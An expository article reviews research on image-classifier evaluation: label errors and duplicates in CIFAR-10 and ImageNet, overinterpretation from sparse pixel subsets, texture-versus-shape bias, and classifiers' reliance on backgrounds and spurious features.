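CIFAR-10 has far fewer label errors than ImageNet, probably because its ten classes are easy to tell apart and its creators checked every label. Northcutt and colleagues flagged 275 of the 10,000 test images, and workers rejected the labels of 54 (0.54%). The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 18, too few to show much about which models reproduce label errors. Guo counted a label as wrong if the most common human answer in CIFAR-10H was a different class, which gives an error rate of 0.8%. The best classifier in Guo's study also misclassified 0.8% of the test images, so label errors could account for many of its apparent mistakes.

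Near-duplicates are more common. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network and used it to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with one in the test set, or 3.25% in total. Most duplicates came from the same photograph with a different crop or colouring, and none were exact copies. Recht and colleagues had counted about 8%. *Datamodels* (2022) uses another slightly different definition, counting two images as duplicates if they show the same scene.

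Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR-10. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, a relative increase of about 10%. The paper's abstract, which also covers CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), gives the relative increase as 9% to 14%. Two networks swapped places in the ranking, but they had been only 0.01 points apart.

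The rise in error probably overstates the effect of duplicates. ResNet-110 made no errors on test images with a duplicate in the training set. If it got all 325 affected images right, deleting them would have raised its error rate from 5.26% to about 5.44%, but replacing them raised it to 5.77%. On that assumption, it got about 51 of the 325 new pictures wrong, or 16%. The ResNet-110 that Recht and colleagues tested made errors on about 15% of CIFAR-10.1, whose pictures also came from what was left in Tiny Images. The replacements therefore seem to introduce a little of the same unexplained shift as CIFAR-10.1.

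### Why hard test sets collect wrong labels

When models score near the maximum on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. This can fill the new test set with label errors, because a correct prediction is marked wrong when the label is wrong. For example, all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers were marked wrong on the same 1,892 validation images. Of the 1,833 of these with a verdict in ReImageNet, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

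The result follows from how often each kind of image survives the screen. If π is the share of wrong labels in the original set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f the share of all images that survive, then

share of wrong labels among survivors = π × c / f

About 21% of wrongly labelled images survive all 66 classifiers, compared with 1.6% of correctly labelled ones. Overall, 3.75% of images survive, so the formula gives the share of survivors with wrong labels as 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or about 61%. Correctly labelled images drop out faster as classifiers are added, because some model eventually recognises the object. Each time a screen halved the number of survivors, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.4.

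Another 26% of the images that pass the screen have a valid label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model identifies, which is what the builder of a hard test wants. The screen finds label errors about as well as ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the official label. Among the same number of images from the bottom of that ranking, 58% have wrong labels.

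ImageNet-Hard is a published test set of images that the image–text model CLIP got wrong in all of 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images came from ImageNet. By ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the ImageNet images that Guo could check have no correct answer among those the test accepts. Guo then rescored 103 models on the images that do contain an ImageNet class, accepting only classes that ReImageNet found there. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained credit on 26% of its former errors and lost it on 13% of its former successes. No model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

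ImageNet-A is an exception. It also consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, but one person who relabelled a sample of 200 for Guo found wrong labels in only 10% of the images they could decide on, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The ResNet was limited to 200 classes when the pictures were screened. This removed many images that it would otherwise have confused with one of the other 800 classes, whether or not their labels were right, so the screen was stricter but not much better at selecting wrong labels. But when Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's validation images, 24% of those that passed had wrong labels. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the final step in building ImageNet-A, which was to choose clear pictures of single objects by hand. The 10% is also uncertain, because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. Counting those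 as all right or all wrong gives a range of 7% to 37%.

A hard test set is still hard after its labels are checked. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 checked ones, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

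## Can classifiers succeed on pixels that mean nothing to people?

An image classifier can predict the correct label from pixels that no person would accept as evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that CIFAR-10 networks could be at least 99% confident in a class when only about 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels were visible. They also trained new networks on images reduced to 5% of their pixels, and these reached nearly normal test accuracy. They concluded that the sparse pixels are real statistical patterns in the dataset. The finding about confidence is solid, but the conclusion about the dataset is less certain because the program that chose the pixels used the whole image and a trained network's output for it.

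### What counts as overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in image regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their test requires that networks can classify new images from such regions and that people cannot.

Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation need not lower test accuracy, because the same meaningless patterns can appear in the test images. It also differs from an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Carter and colleagues' experiments change the picture much more, keeping the original colours of the visible pixels and replacing the rest with a single flat colour, but the network's answer is usually right.

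### Finding a sufficient input subset

Write f_c(x) for a network's confidence that image x belongs to class c, and x_S for the same image with every pixel outside the set S masked. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. Carter and colleagues mask a pixel by giving it the average colour of the dataset. They find the subset by backward selection:

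1. Take the class that the network predicts for the full image.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, on its own, and record the network's confidence in that class.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is masked. This ranks the pixels, with the last to go counting as the most important.
5. Start from a blank image and restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

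An image with p pixels needs p(p + 1)/2 runs of the network. A CIFAR-10 image needs about 525,000 runs, which took 30 to 60 seconds, and a 299 × 299 ImageNet image would need about 4 billion.

The team therefore devised a faster version for ImageNet, called Batched Gradient SIS. It uses the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask to estimate how masking each pixel would change the confidence, instead of testing pixels one at a time. The program then masks the 100 pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least or raise it most, and recomputes the gradient. About 900 steps are enough for one image. The final subset always meets the threshold, because the program checks it against the network, but it may be larger than necessary.

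Both versions remove pixels that count against the predicted class as readily as they remove irrelevant ones, so confidence can rise as pixels are removed. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence of the three networks in the study was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with only the top-ranked 5% of pixels than with the whole image.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

The three networks were ResNet20, which is small, and the much larger ResNet18 and VGG16. With τ at 0.99, the average sufficient subset was 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. These averages cover only images that the network initially classified with at least 99% confidence, which were 78% to 90% of the test set.

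Neural networks are often overconfident, so the team also rescaled the confidences to match the networks' actual accuracy. The average subset then grew to only 2.9% of the pixels for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18. This check provides little evidence about VGG16, because only 23 images still reached 99% confidence.

For the main experiments, the team kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels (about 51) in every training and test image, whatever the resulting confidence. They compared the results with those from 5% of pixels chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

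| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The ordinary networks were almost as accurate when they saw only the 5% of each image's pixels that the search had selected as when they saw the full image. With random pixels instead, they did no better than chance. New networks trained on the selected pixels did about as well as networks trained on full images, while those trained on random pixels classified about half the test images correctly.

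To find out whether people could recognise images from the selected pixels, the team showed 100 test images to four volunteers, first with 5% of the pixels, then with 30% and 50%. Average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with roughly 94% on full images. The 19.2% is above the 10% expected from guessing, probably because colours hint at some classes. Blue pixels, for instance, suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird.

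The gap between the volunteers' 19% and the networks' 95% overstates how much better networks are than people at using sparse pixels, because the search tailored each subset to one particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave subsets chosen for one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. ResNet20 got 29.2% and VGG16 got 27.5%. Networks that weren't used to choose the pixels were therefore only 7 to 10 points more accurate than the volunteers.

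### What happened on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the team mainly studied Inception v3, a network from 2015. For images that it classified with at least 90% confidence, an average of 9.1% of the pixels was enough to keep the confidence at that level. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound".

The team then kept 10% of the pixels in every image and trained new networks as before:

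| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Full images | Full images | 77.2 | 93.5 |
| Inception v3 | Full images | Selected 10% | 73.9 | 83.4 |
| Inception v3 | Full images | Random 10% | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Inception v3 | Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| Inception v3 | Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.5 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Full images | Full images | 76.1 | 92.9 |
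| ResNet-50 | Full images | Selected 10% | 45.1 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 65.7 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Random 10% | Random 10% | 55.7 | 79.1 |

Random pixels already give 64.5%, so the 71.4% is less surprising than it appears. A tenth of a 299 × 299 picture is about 8,900 pixels, nearly nine times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image, and people can recognise most scenes at CIFAR-10's resolution. The volunteers saw only CIFAR-10 images, so the claim that people cannot make sense of the ImageNet subsets is based on looking at examples.

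In those examples, the kept pixels often lie outside the object. For a pizza they trace the plate and the table, for a giant panda they include bamboo, and for a traffic light they are mostly sky. People can recognise some of these backgrounds, so the kept pixels are not always meaningless. Across 1,000 validation images, the kept pixels were concentrated along the image borders, and Carter and colleagues infer that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds.

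The search method may partly explain the border pattern. On CIFAR-10, the slower search also selected many pixels along the bottom edge for ResNet20 at first, because of how the program broke ties. When the team broke ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. The faster search, the only one they could run on ImageNet, favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 even for networks where the slower search did not. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that every subset is sufficient wherever its pixels lie. But if an image has many sufficient subsets, the location of the one the program finds is weak evidence of which pixels the network normally uses.

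### Masked images are unlike anything the networks have seen

Ordinary training images do not have 95% of their pixels painted over, and painted-over regions can strongly affect a network's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet pictures and giving the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few classes that look like the masking pattern, such as maze and crossword puzzle. Predictions changed quickly even when the team removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to its contents.

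This bias cannot directly explain the high accuracy on selected pixels, because it pushes networks towards wrong answers. It probably explains why ordinary networks fall to chance on random pixels. The search then finds the rare arrangements that keep the original answer despite the masking. The bias also makes a network's behaviour on a masked image weak evidence of how it classifies the full one. A sufficient subset shows that certain pixels are enough on a flat background, but the network may not have relied on them when it had the whole image.

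The choice of background colour may matter as well. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours with LIME, which finds important regions by hiding parts of an image. For a ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed only slightly more than random ones did. Carter and colleagues used only the average colour.

Vision transformers avoid part of the problem because they process a picture as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of partly hidden images that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. Leaving out patches helps little with scattered single pixels, because transformers can only drop whole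 patches.

Carter and colleagues' best answer to the objection is the experiment with new networks. These networks were trained on masked images, so their 92% to 95% accuracy cannot be an effect of unfamiliar inputs. Jain and colleagues confirmed that training a ResNet on images with missing patches greatly reduces the bias those patches cause.

### The search can produce almost any answer

There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose which 51 of 1,024 pixels to keep. With so many subsets, a search may find one that makes the classifier predict any given class, much as an adversarial attack does.

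*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) tested this on a vision transformer, using four ImageNet validation images and five classes picked at random, including gibbon, shovel and Australian terrier. In all 20 combinations of image and class, the gradient-based search found a subset of pixels that the network assigned to the arbitrary class with more than 90% confidence. The paper concludes that a sufficient subset does not necessarily explain the network's original prediction.

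The sample is very small, but 20 successes out of 20 would be unlikely if such subsets contained real evidence for the class. The same explanation fits the subsets' failure to transfer between networks, since an arrangement that exploits one network's quirks should have little effect on another. Carter and colleagues instead suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many separate patterns that predict the class, and that each network learns its own selection of them. The other networks score 26% to 29% on the subsets, well above the 10% they score on random pixels, so the subsets contain some evidence that different networks share.

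The reply is again that new networks learned from the selected pixels and then classified new images. A simple control would show how strong this evidence is. Researchers could pick a wrong class at random for each image, search for pixels that make the original network choose that class, and train a new network to predict it from those pixels. Because the random class is unrelated to what is in the picture, any success at predicting it on test images would have to come from the search.

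### The choice of pixels can give away the answer

The most serious objection to the training experiment is that the choice of which pixels to keep can reveal the trained network's prediction. Suppose a program keeps the top half of a picture when a trained network predicts "cat" and the bottom half when it predicts "dog". A new network could match the trained network's accuracy by checking which half is visible, without learning anything about animals. It would do equally well on test images, because the program also runs the trained network on those before choosing which half to keep.

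Real masks are subtler, but they can hold far more information than such a signal requires. With 10⁸⁷ possible arrangements, the positions alone could carry about 288 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

Carter and colleagues searched for pixels that support the predicted class rather than the official label, so that the masks would not reveal the right answer for images the network had misclassified. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this sort of precaution works on average. If a method selects features without using the true label, the selection cannot predict that label better than the full input does. But they also prove that such a method can make the predicted class look more likely than it is, because it may hide the features that count against that class. In their example, leaving out "denies" from a hospital note that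 reads "denies chest pain" could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

The precaution therefore prevents the new networks from beating the best possible classifier, but the pixels could still reveal the first network's answer. When the first network is ResNet18, that answer is right about 95% of the time, so a new network that could infer it from the pixels would also score about 95%.

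Results in the paper's supplement suggest that something like this happened. The team trained each type of network on pixels chosen by the other types. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The first column shows the accuracy on full images of the network type that chose the pixels.

| Pixels chosen by | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
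| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The scores depend almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which was trained on them. ResNet20, which has 0.27 million parameters, gets 92.5% on full images but 94.9% on the 5% of pixels selected by a ResNet18. The effect is even clearer on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage. ResNet20 gets 69.4% on the full damaged images and 75.1% on ResNet18's selections from them, the same score as the ResNet18 that made the selections. Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the patterns are valid for any type of network. It is at least as plausible that the selected pixels encode the prediction of the network that selected them.

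The top-5 scores on ImageNet fit this too. When Inception v3 gets a full image wrong, the right class is among its next four guesses 72% of the time. The figure is 43% for new networks trained on selected pixels and 59% for those trained on random pixels. So the selected pixels convey the original network's first choice well but are worse than random pixels at indicating the alternatives.

### Has anyone trained on the masks alone?

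Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, have done so on CIFAR-10, though with masks from other methods. They were examining ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 for methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining is meant to keep the masked images from being unfamiliar to the network, as in Carter and colleagues' experiment.

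Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a method had marked as important, without the picture's colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the same type of network on full images.

They also describe when a retrained network can make use of the mask. Let I(A; B) stand for the information that A gives about B, and I(A; B | C) for the same quantity when C is already known. Then

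I(masked image; class) = I(masked image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | masked image)

The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which is what researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels some of the second if the mask is hard to make out in the image. When a fixed colour replaces the missing pixels, the mask is fully visible, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Carter and colleagues also filled the missing pixels with a fixed colour.

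To remedy this, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to see. They call the test ROAD. Researchers still consider this a problem, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet specifically to counter it.

The noisy filling lowered accuracy less than the 80% might suggest. For the method with the most revealing masks, networks retrained on the 10% of pixels it ranked highest got 76.9% with the fixed colour and 72.8% with the noisy filling. On the lowest-ranked 10%, they got 65.2% and 60.4%. Either the filling hides the mask imperfectly, or the positions and colours carry much of the same information. So even if a network could score 90% on Carter and colleagues' masks alone, the colours might still be informative. Their experiments always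 kept the colours, so they did not measure how much the positions contributed.

On full images, where there is no mask to use as a clue, the networks trained on selected pixels scored 21% to 42%. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the networks failed to learn patterns present in ordinary pictures, because full images are as unlike their training data as masked images are unlike an ordinary network's. Networks trained on random pixels did no better overall, at 26% to 39%.

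### Random pixels are the cleaner evidence

The positions of randomly chosen pixels reveal nothing about the image, so the networks' accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10 must come from the pixels' colours. On CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set with different pictures, the same networks still got 39% to 41% from random pixels, about four times chance.

So a few dozen scattered pixels contain information about the class, and networks can learn to use it. It is unknown how much of the further rise from 50% to 95% comes from better pixels and how much from the first network's answer. The volunteers saw only selected pixels, so it is also unclear how well people would do on random ones. The volunteers also had no training images, while the networks had 50,000.

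### Do newer networks behave the same way?

Carter and colleagues also ran their gradient search on a vision transformer with 83.9% ImageNet accuracy and found pixel subsets that look just as meaningless, but they show only a few examples. The 20 arbitrary subsets from the relevance-map study also came from a transformer. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its input, did not prevent overinterpretation, judging by examples from one CIFAR-10 network.

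Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) made the largest comparison in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They tested 15 models of five types on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, looking for small sets of pixels that were enough for a model to rank its original class first. Their program, ReX, covers large blocks with a fixed value, finds which combinations of blocks preserve the prediction, and divides those blocks further. It then adds pixels in order of importance until the model again ranks its original class first. The ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA models, which include some of the largest in the study, needed only 5% to 8% of the picture on average. Standard vision transformers needed 10% to 16%, ResNets 13% to 14%, and Inception models 23% to 25%.

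If small subsets are a sign of overinterpretation, newer networks might be more prone to it than older ones. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets may indicate overfitting in the large models. But they also cite earlier studies in which the sets found by the program ReX nearly always overlapped with the object, so a small set from ReX may well show something recognisable. The sets might be small because a strong model needs to see less of an object to identify it.

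The size of a subset also depends on the program that finds it. Inception v3 needed 24% of the picture to keep its top prediction in Kelly and colleagues' study, but only 9% to stay above 90% confidence in Carter and colleagues' study, even though the second requirement is usually stricter. This is partly because Carter and colleagues included only pictures that the network was already confident about. Their search could also pick individual pixels anywhere in the image, while Kelly and colleagues' program, ReX, works down from large blocks.

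The two studies also found opposite patterns in misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient subsets were smaller for CIFAR-10 images that a network misclassified, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified ImageNet pictures in all 15 models. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies used different datasets, searches and definitions of "sufficient", but the link between small subsets and errors is evidently not a general rule.

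### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two ways of reducing overinterpretation: ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks, and input dropout, which deletes each pixel with a probability of 20% in both training and testing. Each method made the sufficient subsets larger. The team counts this as an improvement because their volunteers did better when more pixels were visible.

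This measure is rather indirect. Subsets chosen for one network rarely work for another, so an ensemble may need the subsets of several networks. Combining several meaningless patterns does not necessarily produce a more meaningful one. Even with 30% of the pixels, the volunteers classified only 40% of the images correctly.

Accuracy on other images is a more practical test. The table gives the results for ResNet18, in percent.

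| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (damaged images) | CIFAR-10.1 (new images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1 | 77.0 | 90.3 |
| Input dropout | 94.2 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

The ensemble was more accurate on all three sets, as ensembles usually are. Input dropout raised accuracy by 5 points on damaged images but lowered it by 2.6 points on new, undamaged ones. ResNet20 and VGG16 showed the same pattern, with VGG16 losing 5.2 points on the new images. Deleting pixels during training resembles some of the damage in CIFAR-10-C, so the networks may just have learned to cope with noise. If dropout had replaced meaningless patterns with patterns that generalize better, accuracy on the new images should have risen.

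## Do ImageNet classifiers rely on background, context and texture?

Besides the sparse pixel subsets, which mean nothing to people, classifiers use recognisable cues such as an animal's fur or the feeder beside a hummingbird. ImageNet classifiers clearly use backgrounds. In the two largest tests, giving an object a mismatched background lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points, and a few classes depend much more on their usual surroundings. The well-known claim that these networks rely on texture instead of shape has held up less well, partly because the experiments measure different things.

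### Texture against shape

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur point to the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagree. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, using only pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons for categories such as cat, car and bottle. The score was

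shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which ignores answers that match neither cue. People had a shape share of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks had between 17% and 43%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%, so the bias toward texture is not built into the network. They also tested BagNets, networks that process small patches separately and cannot relate distant parts of a picture. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ImageNet, compared with 10% on the repainted version. A network can therefore reach fairly high accuracy on ImageNet without recognising overall shapes.

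Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment. The "texture" in the repainted images also includes colours and small shapes. It fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the competing shape. And the icons showed silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape. The extra space can't fully explain the networks' answers, because the ResNet-50 trained on paintings mostly followed shape on the same images.

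Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. The test used 800 ImageNet-style pictures and 20 people, who chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

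| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
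| CLIP (image–text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Breaking up local shapes did by far the most damage to every network. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept, so this weakness depends on training as well as the network's design.

The two experiments can give different results without either being wrong, because the first measures which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture conflict, and the second measures how much the network depends on each cue. For example, a network might be able to recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur, but classify by the fur when the two conflict. Its shape share would be 0%, yet it would lose no accuracy when a filter smoothed the fur away, because the outline would be enough.

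Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish texture from shape differently than Burgert and colleagues do. They count a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape, so some of what they call texture is probably what Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

The comparison between cues in the second experiment is also uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the networks more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which ordinary training images don't have. The results are good evidence that these networks don't rely on texture alone, but weaker evidence about how much each cue matters.

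### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Pasting leaves rough edges that could lower accuracy by themselves, so they compared two pasted versions of each test image, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the effect of the background.

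| Network | Trained on | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine broad classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |

The gap was 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes barely changed it. CIFAR-10 classifiers also learn a few broad classes, so they might resemble the networks trained on nine classes, but the study did not test them.

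The paper also reports that, for 87.5% of objects, some background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's, but this is a worst case because the backgrounds were chosen to fool the network. It says one network needed the background for 35% of images because the network classified the full picture correctly but failed when the object had a random background. Some of those failures must come from pasting the object onto a new background, because the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points of accuracy even when the new background was from the right class, compared with 19.9 points when it was random.

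More accurate networks were better at predicting the class from the background alone, but they also had smaller gaps. They had apparently learned to use both the background and the object, and to rely more on the object when the two conflicted.

Newer models still rely on scene context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the original object from 1,137 ImageNet scenes and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They used the weights of ten trained classifiers to rank the pairings by how similar the pasted object's class was to the removed object's class. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar pairings than on the most similar, and it trended downward as similarity decreased for all 35 models, including CLIP. Six representative models also identified the removed object from the scene alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

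The smooth decline depends partly on how one measures similarity. Rankings based on WordNet or on CLIP's text descriptions gave differently shaped curves. Averages over many backgrounds also hide differences between scenes. In some scenes, mostly those with human-made surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

### From a bird feeder to a wrong answer

For some ImageNet classes, a single cue can make a network predict the class even when the object is absent. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes for such cues, which they call harmful spurious features.

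Their method divides a network's score for a class into contributions from different visual patterns:

score for class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Each α measures how strongly image x shows one pattern that varies among the training pictures of class k. The researchers found these patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary.

For "hummingbird", the pictures with the highest α₂ showed bird feeders. When the team had a program alter a plain grey image to increase α₂, a feeder appeared without a bird. They used an adversarially trained network for this because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. Feeders are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and parts of them appear in another 15%. One person reviewed ten patterns per class and a second checked the suspicious ones, which produced a list of 322 spurious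 features in 233 classes.

To see whether the feeder pattern caused errors on real photographs, they searched the 9 million pictures in OpenImages. Among those that their network classified as hummingbirds, they examined the 625 with the strongest pattern. Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird but were also labeled as hummingbirds by three ordinary ImageNet networks. Many showed red flowers, which the pattern also responds to, so the team gathered pictures of feeders from Flickr. Some showed bees on the feeder, and all four networks still classified them as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

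Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal this problem, so Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, all showing a spurious feature without the object. For each class, they calculate how often a network gives a higher class probability to a picture of the object than to a picture without it. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1K averaged between 0.75 and 0.88, which means the picture without the object got the higher probability in 12% to 25% of random pairs.

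Training the ConvNeXt-L network first on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has a separate class for feeders, raised its score from 0.80 to 0.91. These scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice, because the dataset includes only traps that fooled at least two of the four networks used to build it.

The team also reduced the problem without retraining, by deleting the positive contributions of the spurious patterns. This raised the score of VOLO-D5, one of the best networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, from 0.882 to 0.907 without changing its test accuracy of 87.1%. Two networks can therefore have the same ImageNet test accuracy but differ in how easily they misclassify an image of an empty feeder.

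How much a network relies on such cues depends heavily on the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models' accuracy on pictures with strong and weak spurious cues. If one model had a large accuracy gap for a class, others usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models. This suggests that the cues come largely from the data.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, collected 15 classes with especially strong background cues and found that accuracy was lower on images without those cues. The objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre, which makes them harder to see and the background more useful for classification. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports the same pattern across ImageNet more widely, finding that background cues are stronger when the object is smaller or further from the centre.

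In one of the most extreme examples, from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to a background cue lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on selected pictures of loggerhead sea turtles from 97% to 23%. But noise can confuse a network for other reasons. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that earlier tests of this kind found no significant difference between adding noise to spurious features and to the objects. Their own photographs of feeders avoid that problem.

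### Do image–text models avoid these cues?

CLIP and other image–text models did not learn their classes from ImageNet, so they may not rely on the same cues as networks that did. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that existing tests overstated CLIP's robustness because researchers had designed them around the mistakes of ImageNet-trained models. Their CounterAnimal dataset contains photographs of animals in common surroundings and in unusual but plausible ones. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the dataset, it covers 45 animals with labels that match ImageNet classes.

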